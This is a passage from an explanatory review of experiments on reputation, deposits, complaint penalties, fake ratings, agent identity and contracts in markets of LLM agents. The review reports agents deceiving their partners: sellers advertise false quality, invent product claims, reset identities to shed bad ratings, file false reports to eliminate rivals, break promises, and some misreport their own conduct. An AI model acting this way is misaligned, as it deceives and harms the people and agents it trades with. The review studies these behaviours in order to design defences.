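The mix of models may have made that guess harder. Copies of one model are likely to judge a record the same way, so an agent that would reward a good record can expect its copies to do so too. CoopEval's agents met five other models, some of which defected from the start. Ren and colleagues varied their agents' personalities but used one model within each group, and Zhu and colleagues added only agents designed to cheat. These experiments therefore don't test gossip among different companies' models, which is the situation most real agents will face.

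Instructions may also matter. Zhu and colleagues called each agent "far-sighted" in their prompts and reminded donors that the recipient's message might affect how others treated them later. Jung and colleagues found that a one-sentence reminder about the total score over the whole game made Qwen3-8B much better at adapting to its opponent. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative opponents rose from 53 to 80 percentage points. The same reminder did not help Llama 3.1 8B. Jung and colleagues didn't include the reminder in their single-round reputation test, so its effect on how models use a stranger's record is unknown.

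The two studies also used different models. None of Zhu and colleagues' eight was among CoopEval's six, so some of the gap could reflect which models each team chose. The clearest test would be to rerun CoopEval with the same six models and payoffs, but have each agent publish a short verdict on its partner after every round. If cooperation stayed near 41%, the form of the information would no longer be a good explanation for the gap, and the mix of models would become the leading one.

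## Whether ratings stop sellers from lying, and what a deposit adds

Online marketplaces already publish ratings of sellers' past conduct. The problem in these marketplaces is that a seller knows how good its products are, while a buyer finds out only after paying, if at all.

A good rating is worth money to human sellers. In an experiment published in 2006, Paul Resnick and colleagues had an established eBay dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards under his usual name and under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more when they could see his record. Sellers who ruin or change their names lose that premium, but it no longer matters to those about to leave. Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu found in 2010 that negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left, according to *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026).

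### Experts whose customers remember them

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, had GPT-5.1 agents play a market game that other economists had run with people in 2011. Four experts, comparable to car mechanics, compete for four customers over 16 rounds. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and only the expert can tell which. A repair is worth $10 to the customer. The full treatment costs the expert $6 and fixes both problems, while the cheap one costs $2 and fixes only small ones. A dishonest expert can give everyone the cheap treatment and charge for the full one.

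In half the markets, customers could recognise each expert and look back at their own dealings with it, though not at anyone else's. In the other half, the experts were anonymous. The table gives the share of big problems for which experts chose the cheap treatment:

| Experts | Anonymous | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| People (2011) | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, goal: its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
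| GPT-5.1, goal: fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, goal: total payoff | 6% | 3% |

One sentence in the prompt about the expert's goal mattered far more than whether customers could recognise the expert. The experts knew that the game would last 16 rounds, so by the last-round argument a purely selfish expert has no reason to protect its reputation. The customers also gave the experts little reason to be honest, because they mostly went wherever prices were low and kept coming back after being cheated. With selfish experts, the four customers together earned $55 over the whole game when the experts were recognisable and $160 when they were anonymous. They could have earned $102 by staying away. The effect reversed when experts had no stated goal, with customers earning $184 from recognisable experts and $103 from anonymous ones.

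In one-round markets with no rules, GPT-5.1 customers approached only experts whose goal was to raise the total payoff. When a liability rule obliged experts to fix the problem, all customers took part, but selfish experts still charged the higher price for cheap repairs because the rule did not cover prices. Competition worked much less well than the liability rule. In Erlei's earlier *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), AI customers could check which treatment they had received, but none approached an AI expert, even one whose prices gave it no reason to cheat.

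### What lying earns with and without a deposit

A deposit is less drastic than a liability rule, since the seller can choose whether to offer it. Lei and colleagues tested one in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated marketplace with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o. In each of ten rounds, sellers choose what quality to make and what quality to advertise. Buyers see the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, discover the true quality after buying, then give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The platform sets prices at $8 for goods advertised as high quality and $3 for the rest.

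In half the markets, a seller can also back a claim of high quality with an $8 deposit. A buyer that receives something worse can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. These are the results of selling one item:

| Item | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold as high | $4 | $4 |
| Low quality, sold as low | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality, sold as high | $6 | −$4 |
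| The same, with a deposit that the buyer claims | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share *p* of the false claims that carry a deposit, a lie earns the seller 6 − 8*p* dollars on average. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, so lying earns less than honesty when *p* is above 1/4. Buyers should easily exceed that share, because they know the true quality when they decide whether to challenge, and they gain $7 from every justified challenge.

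However, the threshold of a quarter is based on the profit per item, and a seller can make more low-quality items because they are cheaper. With $18 to spend each round, a seller can make nine low-quality items at $2 each, or four high-quality items at $4 each and one low-quality item. If everything sells, a seller who passes off all nine low-quality items as high-quality earns 9 × (6 − 8*p*) dollars, while one who sells the second selection honestly earns $17. Lying is then less profitable than honesty only when buyers challenge more than 51% of false claims.

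Lei and colleagues ran each version five times. The averages per run were:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, sold honestly | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Low quality, sold honestly | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Low quality, sold as high | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |

False sales fell from 13% of all sales under ratings alone to 3% with deposits. The number of false sales varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 21.5 and 9.4, respectively), but the drop is large enough that it is probably real.

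### Nobody lost a deposit

The deposits don't seem to have worked the way the arithmetic suggests. With deposits available, the sellers' total profit was exactly $4 for each honest high-quality sale, $1 for each honest low-quality sale and $6 for each false one, so the 14 remaining lies each earned the full $6 and no seller paid a penalty. Either the liars offered no deposit or buyers didn't challenge them.

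Buyers also had more money than they could spend, and they bought every item on sale, whatever the seller's rating and with or without a deposit. A seller could therefore have lied without offering a deposit and kept the $6. The most profitable strategy in both versions was for every seller to make nine low-quality items a round and advertise them all as high quality, which would have produced 900 false sales per run. The GPT-4o sellers lied much less than this, even with ratings alone.

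So the actual losses from lying don't explain why sellers were more honest when deposits were available. They may have expected buyers to avoid claims without a deposit, since the sellers' instructions warned that buyers might not buy everything. The instructions may also have affected sellers directly, because the version with deposits spelled out that honest sellers keep all their profits and that liars can lose points.

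Buyers were $709 better off with deposits, mostly because sellers made and honestly described 149 more high-quality items, which accounted for about $594 of the gain. The fall in false sales was worth only $127.

Pickier buyers would give both remedies a fairer test. Lei and colleagues calculate what should happen if buyers purchase only when they expect to gain. With no deposits and a known last round, buyers distrust every claim of high quality, so sellers make only cheap goods and each sale is worth $1 to each side. With deposits, buyers can reject any claim of high quality made without one. An honest seller loses nothing by offering a deposit, while a liar would lose $8, so only honest claims carry deposits and each of these sales is worth $4 to each side. The researchers plan to test a market in which buyers have less money to spend.

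### Plans to leave or to change names

Lei and colleagues also interviewed sellers in the ratings-only markets every round, keeping the questions out of the sellers' memory. When asked to imagine that this was the final round and that their reputation would then be deleted, sellers always said they would switch to low quality. When told that they had many bad reviews for past fraud and could start again under a new identity, sellers favoured doing so in 63% of answers. In 43% of answers, sellers said they would exploit the opening rounds, when buyers had no ratings to go by.

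These answers probably overstate what the sellers would do. The questions offered only two options, and the question about the final round described low quality as the way "to maximize profit". In the ratings-only markets in the table above, sellers made 48 low-quality items in the first round but only 10 to 13 in each later round, including the last. If all ten had carried out their stated plan in full, they would have made 90 in the last round.

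The evidence on changing identity is stronger, because sellers could do it. They reset their identities an average of 10.6 times per run, or about once per seller, even though resetting kept a seller from listing any goods that round. In theory, a seller who changes identity can easily exploit partners who trust newcomers, and these sellers evidently noticed that opportunity without being prompted to cheat.

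### Three kinds of financial pressure

In another set of runs, sellers could talk to each other, and the researchers posted a worrying message in their channel at the start. One message announced higher platform fees, another said that a loan payment was due, and the third reported that competitors had cut their prices by 18% to 25%. False sales per run were:

| Message | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
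|---|---|---|
| Platform fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Loan payment | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Price war | 9.8 | 8.0 |

In the price war, the deposit's advantage in curbing lies nearly disappeared, although buyers still gained slightly more with deposits ($1,450 versus $1,351). Lei and colleagues suggest that deposits are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins. But the platform fixed the prices in this market, so the message did not change any seller's margin. The number of false sales also varied so much between the five runs (a standard deviation of 7.8 with deposits) that the price-war result could easily be chance.

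More puzzlingly, sellers under pressure lied much less than sellers without it. With ratings alone, sellers made 45.8 false sales per run in the main comparison and fewer than 10 in each of the pressure tests. In the runs with interviews, sellers listed 131.6 false items. The payoffs were the same throughout, so GPT-4o's honesty depended heavily on other details of the set-up, such as whether sellers could chat. This makes it hard to say how much a deposit would reduce lying in a different market, let alone with a newer model.

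### Other tests of deposits

Deposits have also worked with human buyers. Mehta and colleagues paired language-model sellers with people in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (2025), the study from which Lei and colleagues took their design. The sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them. Deposits reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. This supports the result from the all-AI market but isn't independent confirmation, because Mehta is also a lead author of the TruthMarketTwin study.

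*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) ran 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, through 24 tests of social behaviour, one of which is a deposit game. Two players each deposit 2 points, then either keep or break an agreement to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both keep it and 1 point if both break it. A player that breaks it alone would get 5 points but forfeits its deposit to the other player, which leaves it with 3. The deposit equals the gain from cheating, so a player that expects its partner to cooperate earns the same whether it cheats or not. The main results average this game with five others, so they don't show how the deposit affected the models' behaviour.

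### Penalties when nobody can prove a lie

Before a deposit can be paid out, someone has to establish that the seller's claim was false. Buyers often can't tell whether cotton is organic or whether a cream was clinically tested, and the platform may know no more than they do. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents a penalty for this situation that relies only on complaints.

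The researchers built their market from the catalogues of real brands. Each seller was a language model that saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true features, then wrote its own listing. The researchers counted an added claim as invented if the full catalogue entry didn't support it. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Sellers rarely invented claims when their product was distinctive, but often did when rivals sold nearly the same thing. In those cases, 63% to 80% of added claims were invented, even though the prompt told sellers to include only genuine features. Other ways of asking for honesty didn't reliably help. Buyers running on the same four models made the problem worse by strongly preferring listings with invented features. Even Gemma, the most cautious buyer, chose the dishonest listing 80% of the time when it contained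 a single invention.

The penalty, called CARP, lowers a seller's reputation after each round by

*c* × (1 + *λ* × reputation) × (complaint rate − tolerance),

or by nothing if the complaint rate is below the tolerance. Reputation runs from 0 to 1 and recovers slowly by itself, and *c* sets the overall severity. The tolerance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In this market, satisfied buyers complain about 5% of the time and the tolerance is 7.5%, so an honest seller normally loses nothing.

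The penalty is harsher for sellers with good reputations because buyers believe them more and complain less often about each lie. With *λ* at 3.6, as the researchers set it, a seller with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with a reputation of 0 for the same complaint rate. The platform has to assume how strongly trust reduces complaints because it never learns which buyers were misled.

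Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 89% to 96% under the other penalties tested, which had no such tolerance. CARP also gave the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. A dishonest seller loses reputation and therefore customers, which protects buyers even if the seller keeps lying.

### Did sellers respond to the penalty or to a note about it?

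The penalty alone barely changed how much sellers made up. They became more honest only when the researchers added SPARC, a short note that appears in the seller's prompt after its reputation has fallen. The note, which doesn't mention honesty, says that the score and sales fell because of whatever the seller changed in its last listing, and tells the seller to reverse that change. In a second version, the note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the game, which stopped sellers from going back to lying once their scores recovered.

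To check that sellers weren't just reacting to an extra message, Yang and colleagues gave other sellers a placebo, a note of the same length in the same rounds that only asked them to review the organisation and wording of their listings. The placebo had almost no effect, with or without a penalty. Compared with the placebo and no penalty, the penalty and the lasting reminder together reduced the share of invented claims by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models.

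Explaining the rule in advance worked much less well than SPARC. Some sellers read in every round that unsupported claims lead to complaints, a lower reputation and fewer buyers. About half of the claims these sellers added were still invented, compared with 6% to 31% for sellers that received SPARC. The sellers that read the warning often gave the right reasons for removing a false claim but left the claim in.

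Yang and colleagues conclude that self-interest leads sellers to stop lying once they experience the consequences. The placebo test doesn't establish this, because the SPARC note also contains an instruction to reverse the last change, and a seller that merely obeyed it would behave the same way. A better test would give the SPARC note to sellers whose reputation hadn't fallen. The researchers mention that a version of the note shown in every round made sellers honest even when lying carried no penalty, which suggests the wording accounts for at least part of the effect.

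A platform can impose a penalty on any seller, but the seller's owner writes its prompt and can leave out a note that reduces sales. The platform could send the note as a notification, but the owner could filter that out too.

A seller that knows about the tolerance might try to lie just enough to stay within it. Models told to do this lied far too much, inventing 47% to 77% of the claims they added, and lost their reputations. A seller that calculated perfectly how much it could lie would do better for itself but would mislead only about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. The penalty fails when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones, because complaints then no longer distinguish liars from honest sellers.

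## What happens when reports and identities can be faked

Agents can fake ratings, complaints and gossip just as they can make false promises. Critics can therefore object that a reputation system only shifts the lying from promises to the records of who kept them. A dishonest agent can smear honest rivals, have accomplices praise it, or return under a new name.

### How many false reports cooperation can survive

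Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma above with a new partner each round, and δ is again the chance of another round. An agent that defects gets a permanent bad record with probability *q*, and one that cooperates gets the same record with probability *f* because of a false report. Partners always cooperate with an agent that has no bad record, so it earns 2 points a round by cooperating. They always defect against an agent with a bad record, which earns 1 point a round.

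Let *D* be the number of points by which a good record beats a bad one over the rest of the game. It is worth 1 extra point now, and an honest agent still has it in the next round with probability δ(1 − *f*), so

*D* = 1 + δ(1 − *f*)*D*, which gives *D* = 1/(1 − δ + δ*f*).

Defecting gains an agent 1 point but raises its chance of a bad record from *f* to *q*, at an expected cost of δ(*q* − *f*)*D*. Cooperating is at least as good when this cost is 1 point or more, which simplifies to

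*q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2*f*.

With δ at 0.8 and no false reports, cooperation requires that at least 25% of defections be recorded. If 20% of honest acts also lead to a bad record, the requirement rises to 65%. When this false-report rate, *f*, is above 37.5%, cooperation is impossible even if every defection is recorded.

False reports do two kinds of damage. They narrow the difference in risk between cheats and honest agents, and they make a good record less valuable because its owner will probably lose it soon anyway. At δ = 0.8, raising *f* from 0 to 20% cuts the value of a good record from 5 points to 2.8.

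When evidence is poor, an escrow holder can demand a larger deposit, but a reputation system can't raise its penalty above the value of an agent's future trade. The calculation is also optimistic, because as false bad records accumulate, agents in good standing will increasingly meet partners that have no good standing left to lose.

### Why a victim might keep quiet

The victim is often the only witness to a defection, so *q* depends on whether victims report it. Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, found that victims may prefer to stay silent. In their example, Ann, Bob and Carol meet in pairs at random times, unseen by the third person. At each meeting, each partner chooses an effort *a*, which lowers their own payoff by *a*² and raises the other's by *a* + *a*². Before choosing, they can tell each other about past meetings. They can leave things out but can't make anything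 up.

Suppose all of a pair's future meetings combined count as much as one meeting today. If people punish only the partners who cheat them, each pair can sustain an effort of at most 1. If everyone automatically learned who had cheated and shunned that person forever, pairs could sustain 2. If cheats can hide their guilt but victims always tell the truth, the limit is 1.25.

But Bob has a reason not to tell the truth. Suppose Ann has cheated him and he then meets Carol, who doesn't know. If he tells her, they both shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other to lose, so they can sustain an effort of only 1, which is worth 2 points to Bob including their future meetings. If he says nothing, Carol makes an effort of 1.25, and Bob can gain 1.25 + 1.25² ≈ 2.8 points by cheating her. Ali and Miller prove that permanent shunning therefore achieves no more than pairs could achieve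 by themselves.

The remedy is to forgive Ann eventually. Bob then wants to be in good standing when she returns, so he has more to lose by cheating Carol. With the numbers above, temporary shunning works better than permanent shunning in any group of four or more, as long as the group forgives its cheats at separate times. But if a bad record disappears with probability *s* each round, the share of defections that must come to light in the earlier calculation rises by *s*.

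Software agents could also sign and publish a notice before each deal. Silence about a deal would then look suspicious, because everyone would know it took place. Ali and Miller show that this makes permanent shunning effective, but only if the agents can also prove what happened in the deal. If Ann and Bob can prove only that they met, both would prefer to say that the deal went well.

*Communication and Cooperation in Markets* (Ali and Miller, 2022) found that the problem also disappears when only one side is tempted to cheat. For example, a buyer that has already paid into escrow can no longer cheat the next seller, so it has no reason to hide what the last seller did.

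Victims may also fear revenge. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions that eBay's founder had to urge users to leave negative feedback, apparently because they feared getting it in return. The gossiping agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiments did not face this risk because they never met the same partner twice.

### False reports against rivals

Zhu and colleagues also added two agents that always defected, praised each other and invented complaints about everyone else. With most of the eight models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the two liars, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and stopped helping partners that kept defecting. In another version, donors could describe their own conduct. The strong reasoning models stayed cooperative and mostly honest, while some weaker ones defected and claimed to have cooperated,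 which reduced their long-run earnings.

False reports do more damage when they lead directly to punishment. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three competitive settings for 15 rounds each, in which agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbot services, or fished in a shared lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report violations. At first, the platform removed any agent that another agent reported.

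All the agents were based on Qwen3-Next-80B, and half were good and half were bad. The researchers made some of the bad agents by training the model on unrelated bad advice and insecure code, and others by prompting it to win aggressively. The three prompts ranged from a general demand to win to an explicit instruction to abuse the reports.

The specially trained agents made false reports in the marketing and chatbot settings to get rid of competitors, although nobody had taught them to. Good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishery, the same agents reported mostly real violations, presumably because removing a rival that overfished left more fish for them. Agents with the aggressive prompt made false reports in the fishery as well, and most of the fleet was gone within three rounds.

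Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports. They scored each by how well it removed agents that broke the rules while sparing those that didn't, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the results across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent:

| Method | What the platform does | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes any agent that another reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 3.14 |
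| Checked | Has a small language model check each report first | 0.92 | 2.17 | 5.07 |
| Backfire | Does the same, and removes the accuser if the report fails the check | 0.72 | 3.03 | 6.83 |
| RepVote | Gives more weight to accusers with accurate records, and checks an agent once the reports against it carry enough weight | 1.25 | 2.58 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | Does the same, with growing penalties for repeated false reports | 1.77 | 2.76 | 4.47 |

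Under RepVote, an accuser's weight is (2 + true reports)/(3 + all reports), so a newcomer starts at 0.67. An agent that mixes lies with true reports can keep much of that weight. It has 0.56 after three true and three false reports, and still has 0.52 after ten of each. EscRepVote counts each further false report more heavily, for example the first as three, the second as six and the third as nine. With those counts, the same agent's weight falls to 0.21 after three of each and 0.07 after ten.

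EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, and Ye and Steinhardt recommend it for platforms that don't know what kind of cheats to expect. Backfire has a higher average, but mainly because it did extremely well against chatbot agents given hints or instructions to abuse the reports. Against the specially trained chatbot agents, it did worse than random removal. Backfire also expels honest agents for a single mistaken report, and the checking model, which has only 0.6 billion parameters, makes mistakes too.

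Gathering evidence over several rounds clearly helped in these simulations, but the agents couldn't change their names. If they could, an accuser with a ruined record could start again under a new name with a weight of 0.67, and an agent that the platform had removed could return the same way.

### Free names make newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick calculated how much players lose when anyone can take a new name for free. Their game is the Prisoner's Dilemma used here with 1 point subtracted from every payoff, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 point and mutual defection 0. Players meet at random and can look up the full history of any name. In each round, a share α of the players leaves for good and newcomers replace them.

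In theory, the players could trust newcomers and still deter cheating by agreeing that everyone will defect forever if anyone defects once, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation. A more robust arrangement is to require newcomers to cooperate with established players, who sometimes defect against them. Cheating is then no longer worthwhile, because a cheat that takes a new name has to go through this treatment again. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to defect against newcomers about 58% of the time.

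Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better than this. If a share α of players leaves each round, players lose α/(2 − α) of the gains from full cooperation, which is 5% when a tenth leave and 14% when a quarter do. The loss is about half a point per player however long the player stays, so it takes the largest share of the gains in markets full of short-lived agents. Starting newcomers on small deals would be less efficient, because nobody receives what the newcomer gives up.

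An entry fee could replace the dues, but it is hard to set when some players are much richer than others. Suppose money matters a hundredth as much to a rich player as to a poor one. A fee high enough to stop the rich player from cheating and paying to come back would be worth more than 100 points to the poor player, which can expect to earn only about 10 points over its whole time in the game.

A fee also has to grow with the amount the agent can steal. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) points out that a good record attracts more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal. A deposit that grows with the agent's business makes stealing less attractive, but it also makes honest work more expensive.

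### One name, many agents

People can change their names, but unlike AI agents, they can't be copied. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, note that if an owner copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same identifier, so it can't be used to tell which is the original. They propose letting only one copy at a time act for the agent. But their system can't stop a copy that is outside its control and still has working passwords. The services that copy deals with would have to block it.

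Copies could also cheat together. With δ at 0.8 and accurate reports, an agent in good standing gains 1 point by cheating and loses 4 points later. If its owner runs five copies under the same name and all of them cheat before the first report appears, the owner gains 5 points but damages only one record. If it needs just one agent afterwards, it loses 4 points later and still has a net gain of 1. To prevent this, partners would have to limit how many deals one name can have open at once.

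A restarted agent may also behave differently under its old name. Zhao and Zhao consider an agent the same if it keeps its identity, memory and code, even if its language model is replaced. In one of their tests, they moved an agent from Codex to Claude, and it kept its name, memory and task history. After such a change, partners may be relying on a record built with a different model.

### A public registry of agents

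ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating AI agents on public blockchains, shows what can happen when names and ratings are almost free. It went live on Ethereum in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers all the registrations and ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May, about 173,000 agents and 155,000 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders, and only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file that listed a service.

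| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by opening another account. Security researchers call the use of many fake identities a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from the same source. This is indirect evidence that one person controls the accounts, since unrelated people may also get their first funds from one place, such as an exchange. But reviewers in the largest groups also went through long lists of agents and gave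 them the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

Fake ratings can hurt an agent as well as help it. Among agents that also had unflagged ratings, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A single rating can be enough to do either, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and scores have practically no limits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero.

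In the earlier calculation, a rival can raise *f*, and a cheat can lower *q* by burying true complaints, for a few cents at most. The stakes were still small. The median agent on Base had received 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it, and they did not establish that anyone lost money because of a fake rating. The standard's designers warn against using unfiltered averages and expect others to build better scores on top of the registry, but Xiong and colleagues found that the system for judging reviewers didn't exist yet.

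### Tying names to people

Some defences don't require anyone to reveal who they are. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry use medians or trimmed averages, require proof of a real deal, and limit the total influence of accounts with a common funder. They also suggest that reviewers put up a stake that they lose if a rating proves false. Proof of payment alone wouldn't be enough, since an owner can pay itself through a second account.

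*AgentValve* (2026) limits fake identities through a network of trust. Fakes can vouch for one another, but this doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to them. An honest newcomer whom nobody vouches for is presumably treated no better than a fake, so this system also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

A stronger defence is to link each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car's licence plate. It also proposes an ID for each running copy of an agent, because copies of the same model may have different users and behave differently. An ID could link an agent to any helpers it creates, so that it couldn't escape blame by splitting a harmful task among them. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that verifies both the operator, through biometrics,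 and the exact program that ran. This would make it harder to earn a good record with one program and then cheat with another.

The obvious drawback of identity checks is reduced privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that the checks could expose users to data leaks and discourage whistleblowers, though they stress that an agent can be linked to a person without publishing the person's name. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), national infrastructure in China already hides the identity behind an agent from all the businesses involved and reserves disclosure for a legally authorised body.

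Friedman and Resnick suggested another solution in 2001. An intermediary checks each person's identity and signs one pseudonym per person for each marketplace. The pseudonym is encrypted when the intermediary signs it, so the intermediary knows that the person has one but not what it is. A person who cheats can't get a second signed pseudonym for that marketplace, and other players can safely distrust anyone without one. Honest newcomers then no longer have to accept poor treatment while they build a reputation. With software agents, the limit would have to apply to owners, since an owner can create any number of agents.

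All these schemes depend on whoever issues the identities or certificates. Chan and colleagues cite the case of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that the websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those it didn't.

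## How well contracts work when the agents write them

Most of the contracts that agents proposed in CoopEval were sound, but Tewolde and colleagues used games in which each player makes a single choice. Many real deals involve a series of steps, so the parties have to decide which steps the contract should cover, and someone may later have to interpret it.

*Get It Cooperating* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an early study, fixed the form of each contract and let GPT-4 agents choose only the size of the payment. Contracts tripled total earnings in a Prisoner's Dilemma and raised them by 40% in a public goods game and by 33% in Harvest, where agents gather apples that grow back faster when other apples are nearby. The Harvest contract made an agent pay the others whenever it picked an apple in a sparse area. When only half the agents could use contracts, that half earned more than the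 rest. But when agents could also choose whom to contract with and for how many rounds, they did worse. The study ran each version only five or ten times.

### A board game with late deliveries

Wyse and colleagues built a benchmark, CT-Bench, to test contracts that agents negotiate for themselves. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top left corner of a four-by-four board, and both want to reach the bottom right corner. Those two corner tiles are green. Of the other 14 tiles, seven are red and seven are blue.

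To enter a tile, a player gives up one chip of that tile's colour. Red starts with 14 red chips and 2 green, and Blue with 14 blue and 2 green, so neither has any of the other's colour. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. If both reach the goal in six moves, the fewest possible, they have 20 chips left between them and score 140 points together, the maximum.

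The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can finish alone. On another 20, each needs exactly two chips from the other. On the remaining 40, Red can finish alone but Blue needs Red's help.

In the main version, players don't swap chips on the spot. They promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, and when the time comes they can refuse. Refusing saves a chip worth 5 points, and a player that needs nothing more from its partner has no selfish reason to pay. The prompt told all the agents to be selfish. Without a contract, they defaulted on these promises at very different rates:

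| Model | Promises broken |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 53% |
| Qwen3-30B | 94% |

In Shi and colleagues' one-shot games, Qwen3-30B broke fewer announcements than any of the other eight models. A partner can evidently predict little about how a model will behave in one setting from its record in another.

### Three kinds of contract

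Before the first move, the players could exchange up to eight messages to agree on a contract. The researchers tested three kinds:

| Contract | What the players agree on | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Coded tiles | Which tiles each will pay for | A judge model turns the deal into a list, both players confirm it, and software moves the chips. A player that can't pay scores 0 |
| Natural-language tiles | Which tiles each will pay for | At each move, the judge rereads the whole negotiation and decides whether the deal covers that tile |
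| Coded points | How many points, from 0 to 20, each will give the other for reaching the goal | Software transfers the points at the end |

Only the coded tile contracts clearly helped. They raised the average joint score from 0.77 of the maximum to 0.89, while the score was 0.78 with points contracts and 0.75 with natural-language contracts. On the boards where each player needs the other, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded tile contracts and 46% with natural-language contracts.

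Nearly all of the improvement came from three models. With coded tile contracts, Qwen3-30B's joint score rose from 0.52 to 0.82, Qwen3-235B's from 0.66 to 0.90 and GPT-4.1's from 0.72 to 0.88. Haiku and Maverick already scored above 0.9, so they had little to gain. Scout had more room to improve and broke half its promises, but its score didn't rise.

Coded contracts also made much less difference when players could swap chips immediately. The joint score rose only from 0.81 to 0.84, which could be due to chance. This fits the argument that a binding contract is most useful when one side has to deliver later.

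Points contracts gave each player a stake in the other's success but did not enforce individual promises. The average default rate barely changed, from 32% without a contract to 30% with one. The contracts did a little better on boards where both tiles next to the goal have the same colour. On these boards, one player controls whether the other can make its second-to-last move, and may no longer need anything in return. Points contracts cut defaults by the player in control from 30% to 21%.

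### Why plain language did worse than no contract

The natural-language contracts covered as many tiles as the coded ones, about 1.3 per player. Each player needed two chips from the other, so under both kinds of contract the players usually had to make further promises to get the rest. Under natural-language contracts, they often didn't try. They proposed 1.4 further deals per game, compared with 3.0 under coded contracts, and accepted half as many. When players declined to trade, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time under natural-language contracts and 74% under coded ones.

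Wyse and colleagues conclude that the agents relied too heavily on the natural-language deal. A coded list probably makes it easier to see which tiles are missing, though they didn't test this. The judge doesn't seem to be at fault, since it made only three mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved. But that check would have missed any moves the judge wrongly refused.

Results for individual models support the explanation. These are the average points per player on boards where each needs the other, out of a possible 70:

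| | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 70.0 | 60.9 | 5.8 |
| Coded points | 70.0 | 64.0 | 9.2 |
| Natural-language tiles | 39.1 | 46.8 | 42.5 |
| Coded tiles | 65.0 | 63.5 | 50.0 |

Natural-language contracts helped Qwen3-30B, whose promises were almost worthless without enforcement. They hurt Haiku and GPT-4.1, which had been keeping most of their promises. Both models made fewer promises under the contracts, and they lost more from that than they gained from enforcement. Haiku did 5 points worse even with the coded tile contracts.

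### Contracts between different models

The main results come from games between copies of the same model, with one run per board for every model except GPT-4.1, which had five. The extra runs didn't change the ranking of the contracts for GPT-4.1, but they changed how often both players finished with natural-language contracts by 10 percentage points, so small differences between single runs mean little. None of the six models is close in capability to the strongest ones of late 2026.

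The researchers also paired GPT-4.1 with two other models on the boards where each player needs the other. The model named first played Red and opened the negotiation, and its points come first:

| Pair | No contract | Coded tiles |
|---|---|---|
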